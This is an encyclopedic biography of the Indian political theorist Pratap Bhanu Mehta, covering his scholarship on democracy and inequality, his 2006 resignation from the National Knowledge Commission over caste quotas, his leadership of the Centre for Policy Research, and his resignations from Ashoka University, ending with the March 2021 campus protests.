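# Pratap Bhanu Mehta: political theorist, institution builder and columnist

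## Education, teaching and scholarship

Pratap Bhanu Mehta (born 1967) is an Indian political theorist. He studied at Oxford and Princeton, joined the Harvard faculty in 1997 and moved in 2001 to Jawaharlal Nehru University (JNU), a public university in New Delhi. From 2004 to 2017 he led the Centre for Policy Research (CPR), a New Delhi think tank, and for part of that time he sat on the National Knowledge Commission, which advised the prime minister on education. He then became vice-chancellor of Ashoka University, a private liberal arts university in Sonipat, Haryana. He stepped down as vice-chancellor in 2019 but stayed on as a professor until he resigned in March 2021. He has since returned to Princeton as a visiting professor. For much of his career he has also written opinion columns for the daily The Indian Express.

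Many online biographies are out of date. Harvard University's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, for example, mentions his teaching at Ashoka but still lists him as president of CPR. The Social Science Research Council's more recent *Pratap Bhanu Mehta* lists him as a senior fellow at CPR.

A vice-chancellor is the executive head of an Indian university, while the chancellor's post is largely ceremonial. The United Progressive Alliance (UPA), a coalition led by the Congress party, governed India from 2004 to 2014. Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has been in national government since then.

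Reservation is India's system of quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes in public universities and government jobs. Arora (2010), in *The Dance of Indian Democracy*, traces the case for it to B. R. Ambedkar, the architect of the constitution, who argued that universal suffrage alone would replace the British with an upper-caste elite. The older quotas, 22.5 percent in all, are for the Scheduled Castes (the former "untouchables", now often called Dalits) and the Scheduled Tribes, and they extend to seats in the legislatures. The Other Backward Classes, a much larger group of castes underrepresented in education and office, gained a 27 percent quota in government jobs in 1993 and in central government institutions of higher education in 2008. Together the quotas then covered nearly half of those jobs and student places.

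### Oxford, Princeton and Adam Smith

*Professor Pratap Mehta*, from St John's College, Oxford, lists him as a student of Philosophy, Politics and Economics from 1985. He took a first-class degree and went on to a doctorate in politics at Princeton.

His thesis, *The Natural Career of the Imagination* (1994), treats Adam Smith mainly as a moral philosopher. It begins with the problems that Smith inherited. Natural law theorists had separated justice from beneficence, which left their successors to explain what obliges people to practise either. Francis Hutcheson and David Hume had recast the debate over the nature of the virtues. Bernard Mandeville, who wrote *The Fable of the Bees*, had raised the more damaging doubt that morality involves pretence if people form their moral selves by imagining how others see them.

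On Mehta's reading, Smith's reply rests on an account of the imagination. In Smith's theory, a person judges someone else's conduct by imagining himself in that person's situation and asking whether he would feel the same. Smith called this mechanism of moral judgement sympathy, using the word more broadly than pity. Mehta also argues that an adequate moral psychology must explain non-moral behaviour, and he examines Smith's account of economic motives and of the authority that some people hold over others. In the last part of the thesis, Mehta puts conflict at the centre of Smith's view of history and considers what that implies for the idea of rational politics in a modern society. He returned to Smith in "Self-Interest and Other Interests", a chapter in *The Cambridge Companion to Adam Smith* (2006), and again in a newspaper column on *The Wealth of Nations*.

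### Teaching posts

Harvard appointed him associate professor of government and of social studies in 1997, according to the timeline in Infosys Prize's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, and he also held a visiting professorship of government there. He became professor of philosophy and of law and governance at JNU in 2001, but by 2004 he had left to run CPR. Carnegie Council's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta*, a profile from his JNU years, describes him as a regular columnist for three of India's largest newspapers who was writing a book provisionally titled *The Idea of Constitutionalism*. Later lists of his publications do not include it. While president of CPR, he was also a member of New York University School of Law's global faculty, according to an author's note in the Journal of Democracy.

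The Social Science Research Council credits Mehta with one book of his own, *The Burden of Democracy*. His other scholarship consists of articles, chapters and edited volumes.

### The Burden of Democracy

Penguin published the book, a long essay for general readers, in 2003. The Book Review (2004), an Indian review journal, introduced it as the first in a series called Interrogating India. It placed the series between newspaper reading and academic writing, where the novelist Arundhati Roy had already found readers for her essays on dams and the nuclear bomb. The 2017 reissue has 192 pages.

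*The Burden Of Democracy* (Mehta, 2017) starts from how unlikely Indian democracy was. The founders of the republic gave the vote to a largely illiterate population without property, and political scientists long doubted that the result could last. Arora recalls Robert Dahl's judgement that India lacked all the favourable conditions. According to Penguin's outline of the reissue, Mehta holds that politics has nonetheless created real opportunities for people to take part in society. He argues that people want self-respect from democracy above all. This is a lot to ask of a form of government, since an election can change who holds office without changing how an employer speaks to a servant.

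Mehta thinks Indian citizens can secure the self-respect they seek only by acting together. In his view, persistent social inequality makes this harder, as does a mistaken view among Indians of what the state is for and how to organise it, which has left officials accountable to nobody in particular. He therefore sees Indian democracy's task as partly moral, because it must recover a sense of responsibility as well as repair the institutions of the state.

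In a later essay, *India: Why We Don't Talk About Inequality*, Mehta (2012) argues that inequality lowers self-esteem at both ends of society. The poor are constantly reminded of their rank and come to believe that achievement is beyond them. The privileged fear that they will lose everything if they make any concession, and they take talk of inequality as a personal accusation. Trust falls as social distance grows. Everybody hopes that the system will change but leaves the work to someone else, perhaps the state. Mehta adds that the more unequal a society is, the harder its members find it to imagine themselves in another person's position. He does not mention Smith at that point, but the idea is close to the subject of his thesis. If moral judgement depends on imagination, a steep enough hierarchy will disable it.

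Inequality also distorts politics. For decades after independence, Mehta writes, poor voters were so vulnerable that they put survival first. They attached themselves to patrons and used corruption to get what they could, and so took part in their own oppression. Such dealings don't make the state accountable, and its failures then deepen the distrust. Well-off citizens who might have supported public action against inequality recoiled from a state that seemed to serve itself. The poor saw it as an oppressor, or at best as a source of small favours. *State and Democracy in India* (2012), Mehta's article in the *Polish Sociological Review*, describes the paradox that representative government is not always responsive. He attributes this to both the structure of the state and the forms of politics that inherited inequality produces.

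The argument is weakest in its step from inequality to unaccountable government. The social anthropologist John Harriss studied the same puzzle through public services in *Is Government in India Becoming More Responsive?* (2010). He begins by noting that poorer Indians often vote in greater numbers than richer ones, and that voters regularly throw governments out. Yet doctors and nurses are absent from public clinics, and many children who have spent years in state schools cannot read a simple text. Harriss explains this using the political scientist Kanchan Chandra's idea of a "patronage democracy", in which the state controls jobs, credit, water and rations, and officials have wide discretion over who gets them. A politician who can hand out such favours has little reason to campaign on better schools, and voters have little reason to believe him if he does. Harriss takes this last point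 from Philip Keefer and Stuti Khemani, who blame the lack of credibility on the history of party competition, social divisions among voters and poor information about services.

Much of this fits Mehta's account, especially the role of social division, but it can be explained by politicians and voters responding sensibly to incentives, without a theory of self-respect. Harriss also reports large differences between Indian states. Tim Besley and Robin Burgess measured how responsive state governments were in providing food and disaster relief, and found that responsiveness was only weakly related to economic development. Governments were more responsive where turnout had historically been higher, elections more competitive and newspaper circulation larger. In Kerala, communist parties organised poor people around public services, and regional parties in Tamil Nadu also mobilised them collectively.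 Both states have the same constitution as the rest of India and caste hierarchies of their own. Inequality may therefore make collective action harder, but organisation and information can overcome this, and a general argument about Indian society does not explain where they will.

Self-respect better explains why so much Indian politics is about representation. Arora quotes Kanshi Ram, who founded a party of the lower castes, telling an audience in 1991 that reservation "is not a question of our daily bread" but of taking part in government. Mehta accepts in the 2012 essay that movements of the oppressed have given their members a new dignity, and says that if anything in India has been revolutionary, the change in Dalit consciousness has. He objects to the measure of equality that came with it. A poor person who becomes middle class no longer represents the poor, but a member of the Mala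 caste who becomes rich still counts as a Mala when parties and officials tally each caste's share of power. Equality between classes would mean abolishing class, whereas equality between castes, in this sense, leaves caste in place and even requires the state to keep recording it. Mehta thinks the attention to shares has crowded out both class and everyday discrimination.

Arora answers several arguments like Mehta's, though without naming him. He says that caste politics mostly reflects existing divisions, and that a quota based on income cannot remedy exclusion based on caste, any more than it could remedy exclusion based on sex. One of his examples partly supports Mehta. In Andhra Pradesh the Malas came to dominate the Scheduled Castes quota at the expense of the Madigas and others, until the state divided it into four. This illustrates Mehta's warning that a simple count of caste shares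 can hide inequality, although the state's remedy was a finer count. The two disagree mainly about whether official categories keep caste alive or only record it while discrimination lasts. Arora would keep reservations, with regular reviews, until the gap in results closes. Reviews would not answer Mehta's objection, because he doubts that a politics of shares will ever lower the barriers between castes in classrooms, workplaces and homes.

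Religion plays a smaller part in his explanation than readers might expect. In *World Religions and Democracy*, Mehta (2004) argues that modern Hinduism was receptive to democracy because it offered reformers one plausible solution to a riddle of authority they had run into. In the same article, he treats Hindu nationalism as a threat to democracy and looks for resources within Hinduism to resist it. In the 2012 essay, he is wary of explaining inequality by Hindu belief at all, pointing out that India produced a great deal of religious dissent that could have served equality, but the social order absorbed it.

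### Institutions and the constitution

Mehta's edited volumes address the other half of the book's argument, the organisation of the state. He edited *Public Institutions in India: Performance and Design* (2005; some lists give 2007) with the political scientist Devesh Kapur, and *Rethinking Public Institutions in India* (2017) with Kapur and Milan Vaishnav. He also edited *The Oxford Companion to Politics in India* (2010) with Niraja Jayal. Oxford University Press published all three.

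The chapter on the civil service in the 2005 volume, by K. P. Krishnan and T. V. Somanathan, is a good example of the approach. India chooses its senior officials by fierce competition on merit, and many are excellent. The service's problems come more from its career rules than from its people. As Harriss reports from the chapter, governments have almost unlimited power to transfer, promote and demote officials. Officials therefore have reason to please politicians, who can give them hard or lucrative postings, and the honest and competent seldom stay long in one place.

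Kapur's chapter in the *Companion* adds a distinction between the "macro-state", which runs economic policy and has generally done it well, and the "micro-state", which has launched many anti-poverty programmes, most of which have achieved little. Harriss borrows an explanation for such contrasts from the development economist Lant Pritchett and the sociologist Michael Woolcock. Setting an interest rate takes much judgement but few decisions, so a handful of experts can do it. An immunisation programme involves many transactions but little judgement, so a central bureaucracy can manage it by routine. Teaching, policing and medical care require judgement in each of a vast number of encounters, and the usual chain of command often fails to manage them. This diagnosis is more exact than the "mistaken view of the state" in *The Burden of Democracy*, and it explains why the same government can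 succeed at some tasks and fail at others. Later writers on Indian governance have nevertheless cited Mehta's book for the blunter claim that the state's own rules serve to avoid accountability altogether.

*The Oxford Handbook of the Indian Constitution* (2016), which Mehta edited with the legal scholars Madhav Khosla and Sujit Choudhry, is a reference work by many contributors and has no single thesis. In the 2012 essay, Mehta gives his own view of the constitution. He argues that Indian nationalists needed to show they spoke for a people, which meant granting its members political rights, and so political equality became the easiest kind to write into law. He regards this as a great achievement, but thinks it reduced the pressure for more substantial equality because the elite could now think of itself as egalitarian. He notes that Ambedkar had feared this.

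### Prizes

Mehta received the Malcolm Adiseshiah Award for contributions to the social sciences in 2010 and the Infosys Prize for political science and international relations, then worth 5 million rupees, in 2011. Infosys Science Foundation's *Infosys Prize 2011* (2011) lists a social sciences jury headed by the economist Amartya Sen that included the political philosopher Michael Sandel and the economists Avinash Dixit and Kaushik Basu. The jury praised Mehta's contributions to political philosophy and social theory, his work on urgent questions of Indian policy, his readiness "to challenge reigning orthodoxies" and his "constructive leadership" of CPR. It named no particular book or finding of his, but its citation for that year's economics winner, Raghuram Rajan, singled out the book *Fault Lines*. In his message of congratulation, Sen mentioned both Mehta's building of research institutions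 and his broadening of public discussion.

He is also a fellow of the British Academy and an honorary fellow of his Oxford college. The Social Science Research Council made him a fellow in 2020 and lists his current project as a manuscript on ideas of religion and global political thought in twentieth-century India.

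## Government advice and the Centre for Policy Research

Mehta succeeded Charan Wadhva as president of the Centre for Policy Research (CPR) on 31 July 2004, according to its *Annual Report 2004-05*. Within a year he also had a government role on the National Knowledge Commission, which the UPA government of Manmohan Singh set up on 13 June 2005 to advise the prime minister on education, research and the use of knowledge in industry, farming and public administration. The two jobs overlapped because CPR housed the commission's office.

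### The National Knowledge Commission

Sam Pitroda, a telecommunications expert, chaired the commission, and the biologist P. M. Bhargava was his deputy. The other members were Mehta, Ashok Ganguly, Nandan Nilekani, the sociologist Andre Beteille, and the economists Jayati Ghosh and Deepak Nayyar. All eight worked part-time and without pay, and they had a staff of up to ten young professionals. They had three years, from October 2005, to produce proposals for reform.

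The National Knowledge Commission said in an overview of its work that it would form a working group for each subject and send white papers directly to the prime minister. The prime minister also headed a steering group of ministers that oversaw the commission. The subjects ranged from adult literacy and public libraries to patents, laboratories and the computerisation of land titles. In the overview, the commission also called for "a cogent government policy" against discrimination in education and employment, and described earlier efforts as fragmented.

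Mehta alone held the title of member-convenor of the National Knowledge Commission, and the post seems to have been largely organisational. A note in the Centre for Policy Research's *Annual Report 2016-2017* records that in October 2005 the Planning Commission, then the government's economic planning body, ordered CPR to act as the Knowledge Commission's secretariat and to keep separate accounts for its grant. When Mehta resigned, he assured the prime minister that the Knowledge Commission would suffer no "logistical harm".

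### The 2006 resignation

In the spring of 2006 Arjun Singh, the minister responsible for education, told Parliament that the government would extend reservation for the Other Backward Classes to centrally funded higher education institutions, including the Indian Institutes of Technology and the country's best-known medical college. Medical students led protests across India. Newspapers called the plan "Mandal II", after the commission whose report had led to the earlier quota in government jobs.

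Six of the Knowledge Commission's eight members opposed the plan, the journalist T. V. Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net. The majority issued a statement asking for more debate before any extension. The government went ahead, and Mehta and Beteille resigned on 22 May 2006, less than a year after the commission was created and before it published its first report in January 2007. St John's College, Oxford therefore gives the wrong dates for Mehta's service, 2005–07.

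Mehta published his letter to the prime minister in The Indian Express. In the text reprinted by Outlook India, *Tokenism More Than Social Justice*, he accepted that achieving equal opportunity "requires radical forms of affirmative action" but objected to numerical quotas. He argued that, at least in north India, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes faced a different order of deprivation from the Other Backward Classes, and that the same policy should not be used for both. He would have kept the existing quotas for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes until someone found a better measure. For everyone else, he wanted the government to consider indexes of deprivation, which could identify disadvantaged applicants more precisely than caste or income alone. He also thought quotas let governments avoid the expensive work of widening access through more good institutions and better scholarships.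 Money from the sale of state-owned firms could help pay for these.

In the rest of the letter, Mehta asked why every college in a country of India's size should follow the same admissions rule, and suggested that some state institutions could use quotas while others designed their own programmes. He was appalled that a group of ministers should set admissions formulas for the whole country. Academics had fought the previous, BJP-led government over its use of education for ideological ends, and he told Singh that the new government, with different objectives, was also treating institutions as "playthings for politicians". He did not accept that the constitution left the government no choice. A recent amendment allowed such quotas but did not require them. Finally, he objected that the policy was "making caste the only reality in India".

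Beteille made the same constitutional point in *Silence By Your Office*, and complained that the prime minister's office had let critics question the commission's competence without defending it. He went further than Mehta on the main issue, writing that India could build centres of academic excellence or give way to caste-based identity politics, "but we cannot do both". Mehta rejected any such choice between merit and social justice.

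The most searching reply came from Mehta's friend Yogendra Yadav, a political scientist at the Centre for the Study of Developing Societies in Delhi, in an open letter that Outlook India reprinted as *Fuel To The Fire*. He shared Mehta's despair at how little room there was for new thinking about social justice, and agreed that the government's plan ignored large differences among the Other Backward Classes. He and the sociologist Satish Deshpande had devised a scheme of "disadvantage points" that counted caste alongside other inequalities, similar to the indexes Mehta wanted. But Yadav complained that the commission's majority had offered no scheme of its own, and so in practice preferred no affirmative action to a caste quota. He also thought Mehta had been too quiet about the protesters, a privileged group whose campaign attacked the idea of social justice itself.

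Yadav asked how many elite medical, engineering or management colleges had ever used their institutional freedom to introduce serious affirmative action. Many had dodged even the legal quotas for Scheduled Castes and Tribes. He added that radical measures of social justice have usually come from the state, and from the top.

In *My letter Is Redeemed*, Mehta answered that the majority had taken only an interim position, asking the government not to extend quotas until it had explored alternatives. He allowed the state "substantial room" to enact radical policies but doubted that all institutions should have to follow one model. He conceded that some of the protesters' symbolism was insensitive but would not demonise them, describing them as comparatively privileged young people facing a shortage of good colleges. "Perhaps I trust society too much, but perhaps you trust the state too much,"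 he wrote. He did not address Yadav's point about the colleges' record, which leaves a gap in his case, since a college that has evaded a legal duty is unlikely to do more when the duty becomes optional.

Some members of the commission defended the policy on other grounds. Bhargava told Padma that quotas would give India a wider pool of talent. Ghosh (2006), in *Without Reservations*, questioned whether the existing system selected on merit at all. She argued that hundreds of candidates at the top of the entrance examinations were equally good, so luck decided many places, and that the examinations rewarded coaching most families could not afford. She accepted that the usual criticisms of reservation had some force, including that it is rigid and that better-off families within a caste tend to take the benefits. She still favoured keeping it because quotas are transparent, cheap to monitor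 and easy to enforce. These are strong reasons not to let each college design its own programme, but weaker reasons to reject an index, which can also award points to applicants by a published rule.

Outside the commission, Kumar (2006), in *Knowledge Commission Must Know Real India*, an article in the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), accused the majority of contradicting the commission's own commitment to widening access. Kumar also likened some arguments against quotas to Hitler's racial theories.

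The government did not change its policy, but it set aside 2 billion dollars for additional university places, partly meeting Mehta's demand for a larger supply. P. V. Indiresan, a former head of an Indian Institute of Technology who sat on CPR's executive committee, warned Padma that the real shortage was of teachers.

### How CPR worked and grew

CPR is a non-profit society founded in 1973 and overseen by a governing board. Its president runs it day to day and serves as the board's secretary. In Mehta's last year the board included retired diplomats, business executives and a former governor of the central bank. It also included the member-secretary of the Indian Council of Social Science Research, a government-funded body that gave CPR grants. CPR calls itself independent and non-partisan, but it has never been wholly separate from the state. Its scholars advise ministries, and ministries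 pay for some of its research.

When Mehta took over the Centre for Policy Research (CPR), money was a concern. In its *Annual Report 2005-06*, he described a continuing "consolidation", in which new projects were expected to bring some financial stability for two or three years and paid for a group of young scholars. He named C. V. Madhukar, Partha Mukhopadhyay, Shylashri Shankar and Lavanya Rajamani. The last three were still publishing or advising from CPR in 2016–17, when Mukhopadhyay chaired a government working group on migration and Rajamani contributed to India's position after the Paris climate agreement.

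By then CPR had teams on climate and energy, environmental justice, land rights, cities and sanitation, and elections. Its Accountability Initiative, which tracked public spending on social programmes, held 40 meetings that year with more than 1,000 local officials to discuss its findings. The sanitation team drafted an urban sanitation policy for the state of Odisha. CPR's scholars published about 471 articles in newspapers and journals that year, and several books, including one of the volumes on public institutions that Mehta co-edited.

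According to its accounts, CPR received about 216 million rupees in grants for named projects in the year to March 2017 and spent about 155 million. Foreign grants paid for roughly 90 percent of that spending, and the actual share from outside India was higher, because CPR classed grants from the World Bank and United Nations agencies as domestic. Its investments, mostly bank and housing-finance deposits, rose from 307 million to 379 million rupees over the year.

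Mehta regarded this mixture of backers as compatible with free research. In the preface to the Centre for Policy Research's *Annual Report 2016* (2016), he wrote that supporters' commitment to the centre's independence made "unfettered inquiry" possible. Foreign grants freed the centre from reliance on Indian ministries and companies, but also exposed it to the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), which requires organisations to register with the home ministry to take money from abroad.

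### Nonalignment 2.0

CPR's best-known product from these years is *Nonalignment 2.0* (2012), a proposed foreign and strategic policy for India. Its eight authors were Mehta, the scholars Sunil Khilnani and Srinath Raghavan, the economist Rajiv Kumar, the retired general Prakash Menon, the former foreign secretary Shyam Saran, the journalist Siddharth Varadarajan, and Nilekani, Mehta's former colleague on the Knowledge Commission. Nonalignment was Jawaharlal Nehru's policy of joining neither bloc in the Cold War. *Nonalignment 2.0* keeps that policy's central aim, which it calls strategic autonomy, meaning that India should define its own interests and preserve its freedom to pursue its own development.

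Most of the recommendations in *Nonalignment 2.0* follow from India's position beside a stronger China. The paper advised India to defend its existing positions on the Himalayan border and, if China seized territory, to be ready to take some elsewhere in return. Meanwhile, India should build up its navy, since geography favours it in the Indian Ocean. The paper recommended close relations with the United States but not an alliance, which might antagonise China too early and leave India exposed if Washington and Beijing later improved their relations. Against Pakistan, it preferred air and cyber power and shallow advances to a deep invasion that could provoke a nuclear response. It argued that all of this depended on economic growth and a working democracy at home.

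Ashley Tellis, a strategist at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, replied to *Nonalignment 2.0* in *Nonalignment Redux* (2012). He welcomed its stress on domestic success but thought autonomy a poor answer to China's rise, and argued that India needed deep strategic partnerships, above all with the United States. The disagreement is partly about time, since *Nonalignment 2.0* relied on strength that India would take decades to build, and Tellis doubted that India could safely wait. One possible reply is that an American alliance would bring immediate risks, and India would still have to defend its Himalayan border with its own soldiers. The Centre for Policy Research was still publishing on strategic autonomy in March 2026, when it released the article *Realism Without Alignment*.

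### Other public bodies

Mehta also served on the Lyngdoh Committee, which J. M. Lyngdoh, a former chief election commissioner, led under a Supreme Court order. The committee reported in 2006 on student elections, where money and violence had become common. Its proposals included a spending limit of 5,000 rupees per candidate and a minimum class attendance requirement. Mehta was also a member of the National Security Advisory Board, a group of outside experts who advise the government.

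In August 2016 Mehta resigned from the executive council of the Nehru Memorial Museum and Library, a research library and archive in New Delhi, over the choice of its director. The post went to Shakti Sinha, a retired civil servant who had been an aide to a BJP prime minister. Mehta wrote that he did not want to be complicit in pushing academic considerations aside. He had resigned ten years earlier with much the same complaint to a Congress-led government, which is evidence that neither resignation was partisan.

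### CPR after 2017

Mehta left CPR in 2017 to lead Ashoka University, and Yamini Aiyar, who had headed the Accountability Initiative, succeeded him. The accounts he signed that July recorded no outstanding income tax demands, and the home ministry had renewed CPR's FCRA registration until November 2021.

CPR's dispute with the government began in September 2022, when tax officials carried out a "survey", a form of inspection, at its office. On 27 February 2023 the home ministry suspended CPR's FCRA registration. The suspension froze more than 220 million rupees of foreign funds, according to Newslaundry's *Year after suspension of licence, Modi govt cancels CPR’s FCRA registration* (2024). By July the tax department had also withdrawn the tax exemption CPR had held for almost five decades, and CPR had cut its staff by more than half, according to Newslaundry's *IT department cancels Centre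 for Policy Research's tax exemption status* (2023). The home ministry cancelled the FCRA registration in January 2024.

Officials gave several reasons. The tax department alleged that CPR had paid people who had not filed tax returns and questioned whether its books were commercial, The Hindu reported. The department also accused CPR of "involvement" in a movement against coal mining in the Hasdeo forest, according to The Northlines' *First FCRA, now think tank CPR loses its tax exempt status*. The home ministry's grounds for cancelling CPR's FCRA licence included that it had published reports on "current affairs programmes". An official quoted in Madhyamam's *Govt cancels think tank Centre for Policy Research's FCRA licence* said CPR's activities were likely to harm the economic interest of the state. The government had earlier told the Delhi High Court that CPR was using foreign money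 for "undesirable purposes".

CPR denied the allegations and went to court. In a statement of 17 January 2024, it called the decision "incomprehensible and disproportionate" and said that it complied fully with the law. It objected mainly that the ministry had treated policy reports on CPR's website as current affairs programming. The FCRA bars makers of electronic news and current affairs programmes from taking foreign money, but if that covers any research report posted online, few think tanks could qualify for foreign funding. Aiyar told The Hindu that CPR had not had an adequate opportunity to be heard.

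CPR was one of many organisations to lose this source of money. The Caravan's July 2026 commentary *Guilt by Association* says that nearly 22,000 have lost their FCRA licences under Modi, and argues that the government wants a civil society that delivers services without criticising it. The official justification is transparency in foreign funding. CPR already depended on foreign grants when Mehta left, which helps explain why the loss did such damage, but there is no evidence that his management caused the government's action.

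CPR survives on a much smaller scale. Its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) gives gross receipts of 9.9 million rupees, less than a twentieth of the project grants CPR received in 2016–17. The water ministry was its main funder, supplying 6.2 million rupees, while another part of the government pursued CPR over tax. CPR's scholars, many of them unpaid, published around 65 articles that year, and one, Pushpa Pathak, financed her own study of the small town of Dhampur.

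The Accountability Initiative has become a separate organisation, the Foundation for Responsive Governance. Srinivas Chokkakula, the current president of the Centre for Policy Research (CPR), wrote of "survival and resilience" in the foreword to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026). He reported that the tax dispute continued but the courts had allowed CPR to keep working. In March 2025, CPR listed 32 staff, including Mehta as an honorary senior fellow.

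## Ashoka University: leadership, return to teaching and the 2021 resignation

Mehta resigned as vice-chancellor of Ashoka University in July 2019, saying he wanted more time for academic work. He resigned his professorship there in March 2021, after a meeting with the founders (the donors and trustees who set up and fund the university), and this time he gave a political reason.

### How Ashoka is funded and governed

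Ashoka, a non-profit university with no single owner, opened in 2014 in an education park in Sonipat, just north of Delhi. Ashoka University said in March 2021 that it had 154 founders and that half of its students received some financial aid. Donors had given 10 billion rupees by 2018, according to a former senior administrator quoted in *Why Pratap Bhanu Mehta’s resignation has upset staff and students of Ashoka* (David, 2021). By 2024 the total had passed 30 billion, according to the university's *Annual Review 2023-24* (2024).

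Many of the founders are entrepreneurs. Ashish Dhawan, who chaired the board of trustees in Mehta's time, set up the investment firm ChrysCapital. According to The Quint, Sanjeev Bikhchandani founded the company behind the jobs site Naukri.com, and Deep Kalra founded the travel site MakeMyTrip. *‘Political liability’ upheaval in Ashoka University* (Vincent, 2021) also lists companies among the founders, including Deutsche Bank, Citibank and the drug maker Dr Reddy's Laboratories.

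Siddharth Yog, another founder, told Careers360 that every donor has one voice, however much they give, and that Ashoka had refused large sums that came with conditions. The one-voice rule limits the power of any single donor, but it protects the university less when many donors share the same worry.

The founders also hold most of the seats on the university's Governing Body. *Who does Ashoka belong to?* (2025), published in the independent student newspaper The Edict, lists seven founders from business, the chancellor, the vice-chancellor and a secretary of the Haryana state government as members. Ashoka University's *Governing Body* also lists a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. Academic matters go through an Academic Council and a Board of Management. Rudrangshu Mukherjee, a historian and Ashoka's first vice-chancellor and later its chancellor, said the only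 academic points the founders had insisted on were high intellectual standards and making the Foundation Courses integral to what Ashoka taught.

Ashoka doesn't depend on government money, but the government can still hurt it. Saikat Majumdar, who teaches English at Ashoka, points out in *Is academic freedom still viable in private Indian universities?* (2021) that many academics there hold foreign passports, so officials could make trouble over their visas. Private universities also need government permission to acquire land and construct buildings. He also says that many donors and trustees are themselves unhappy when faculty criticise the government. The founders' other businesses add to the risk, because banks and drug companies operate under licence and their owners may worry about regulators even if no official ever mentions the university.

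The land for Ashoka's second campus is an example of this dependence. The university acquired the plot at an open auction in 2018, but a national highway planned nearby put its boundaries in doubt. In 2019 Rajesh Garodia, the pro vice-chancellor, told the student newspaper that Ashoka had already lost 12 months. The founders said the problem ended in September 2020, when the highways authority moved the road and a Haryana agency adjusted the plot.

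### Vice-chancellor, 2017–2019

Mukherjee helped recruit Mehta, who succeeded him as vice-chancellor in July 2017. The founders knew Mehta was a critic of the government, since he had resigned from the Nehru Memorial library's council the year before and wrote a widely read newspaper column.

The university was then three years old. Ashoka University's October 2017 account, *The making of a world class university*, describes a plan to hire excellent faculty in every department and admit students without regard to their ability to pay, even if the first classes were smaller than planned. Mehta's task was to add research to this teaching college. Scroll.in's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as professor from Ashoka University* (2021) reported that his successor, Malabika Sarkar, credited him with guiding Ashoka "towards establishing itself as a research university". During his term, the university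 planned to expand its doctoral programmes and campus.

Mehta recruited faculty in person, and in a later letter to them he acknowledged that some had changed jobs or even continents on his word. Neither he nor Sarkar gave figures for these appointments. Some years later, ThePrint described a faculty of famous and well-paid academics and said that Mehta's appointment had brought Ashoka "unparalleled liberal credentials". It also reported a complaint that the hiring lacked diversity and had produced a liberal and left-wing echo chamber. Students told David they had heard second-hand that when police brought charges against professors, Mehta had kept the papers from reaching the professors.

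In 2017, the year he took up the post, Mehta and his regular co-editor Devesh Kapur published *Navigating the Labyrinth*, a collection on higher education in India. In his letter to the faculty, printed in LiveWire's *Dear Superheroes* along with one to his students, Mehta wrote that when Ashoka was being planned, he and others expected four obstacles to building a great Indian university: bureaucratic regulation, political patronage, money and a lack of institutional vision. He thought Ashoka had been a pioneer in overcoming all four. By 2021 he saw a fifth they had never imagined, how to build liberal universities "in a country marked by illiberal politics". He noted that colleagues in public universities had faced it for some time.

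### The 2019 resignation

Mehta announced on 20 July 2019 that he would step down as vice-chancellor on 1 August. Mukherjee had accepted the resignation, and Sarkar was to take over (Mohan, 2019, *Pratap Bhanu Mehta quits as Ashoka University VC*). In his letter, Mehta said that running a university left him too little time to write. "I had lots of freedom but little time," he wrote (full text in ThePrint, 2019, *Pratap Bhanu Mehta resigns as vice-chancellor of Ashoka University*). He said the university had fully supported his work, including his writing. He expected speculation about the timing and explained that he wanted to leave before the academic year began.

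People still speculated about why he gave up the post. ThePrint reported that an Intelligence Bureau note that January had called Mehta an unrelenting critic of the government, and that people believed Ashoka had recently come under official pressure. Unnamed university sources later told The Wire that the trustees had been unhappy with his newspaper pieces in 2019, and that he stepped down because he would not stop writing.

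One founder, Gurcharan Das (2021), has partly confirmed the unhappiness. In *A tale of two heroes*, he recalls that Mehta's strong views began to worry the university soon after he arrived, but Dhawan refused to restrain Mehta. When asked for advice, Das suggested that Mehta keep writing but drop Ashoka's name from his byline. Das nevertheless accepts Mehta's explanation for leaving, which Mehta also gave him in person.

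The stated reason is believable, because Mehta did go back to teaching and later called those two years an absolute joy. But it may not have been the only reason. A vice-chancellor speaks for a university in a way that a professor does not, so the move would also have reduced the founders' discomfort. In 2021 he joked to his students that he had tried swimming in the same river twice "by resigning twice", but he did not say that the two resignations had the same cause.

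### March 2021

Mehta's second resignation followed a meeting with the founders. According to The Quint's *Ashoka Trustees’ Meet, Plot or News Columns*, The Indian Express cited unnamed sources as saying that Dhawan and another trustee, Pramath Raj Sinha, attended. Dhawan did not answer when The Quint asked whether the trustees had wanted Mehta to leave.

Mehta's letter to Sarkar, reproduced in ThePrint's *My writing is perceived to carry risks for Ashoka University*, is dated Monday 15 March, though several reports place the resignation on the 16th. He wrote that after the meeting it was "abundantly clear" to him that the university might consider him "a political liability". He said that his public writing in defence of constitutional values was seen as a risk and that he was resigning in Ashoka's interests. He asked to leave immediately but offered to finish his one class informally. He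 also asked the university to look after his driver, who had changed jobs to come with him.

News of the resignation broke on Wednesday 17 March. When students asked Mehta about it in class, he mentioned the troubles of Bollywood and the Supreme Court and told them to "join the dots". The university praised his work and declined to say whether his columns had played any part. Later that day, The Edict's *Pratap Bhanu Mehta Resigns, Paving The Way For A New Plot* cited an anonymous source who said, on the word of a senior faculty member, that the founders had endorsed the resignation because it would make it easier to acquire land for the new campus. The source also hinted that the deal included official recognition of a fourth-year diploma.

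Arvind Subramanian, who had been chief economic adviser to the Modi government, resigned the same day. He had joined Ashoka only the previous July, to teach economics and set up a centre for economic policy. Scroll.in's *Arvind Subramanian resigns from Ashoka University after Pratap Bhanu Mehta’s exit* prints his letter, which became public on Thursday. He wrote that he knew the constraints on the trustees and had admired how they handled them. But he found it "ominously disturbing" that "even Ashoka – with its private status and backing by private capital" could not protect academic expression. He agreed to stay until the end of the academic year.

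On Thursday morning Bikhchandani emailed students and staff to say that Mehta was thinking about withdrawing his resignation. That afternoon nearly 100 students and faculty members protested on campus. The faculty said in a statement that it was "quite plausible" that Mehta had lost his post for criticising the government, and warned of a "chilling precedent".

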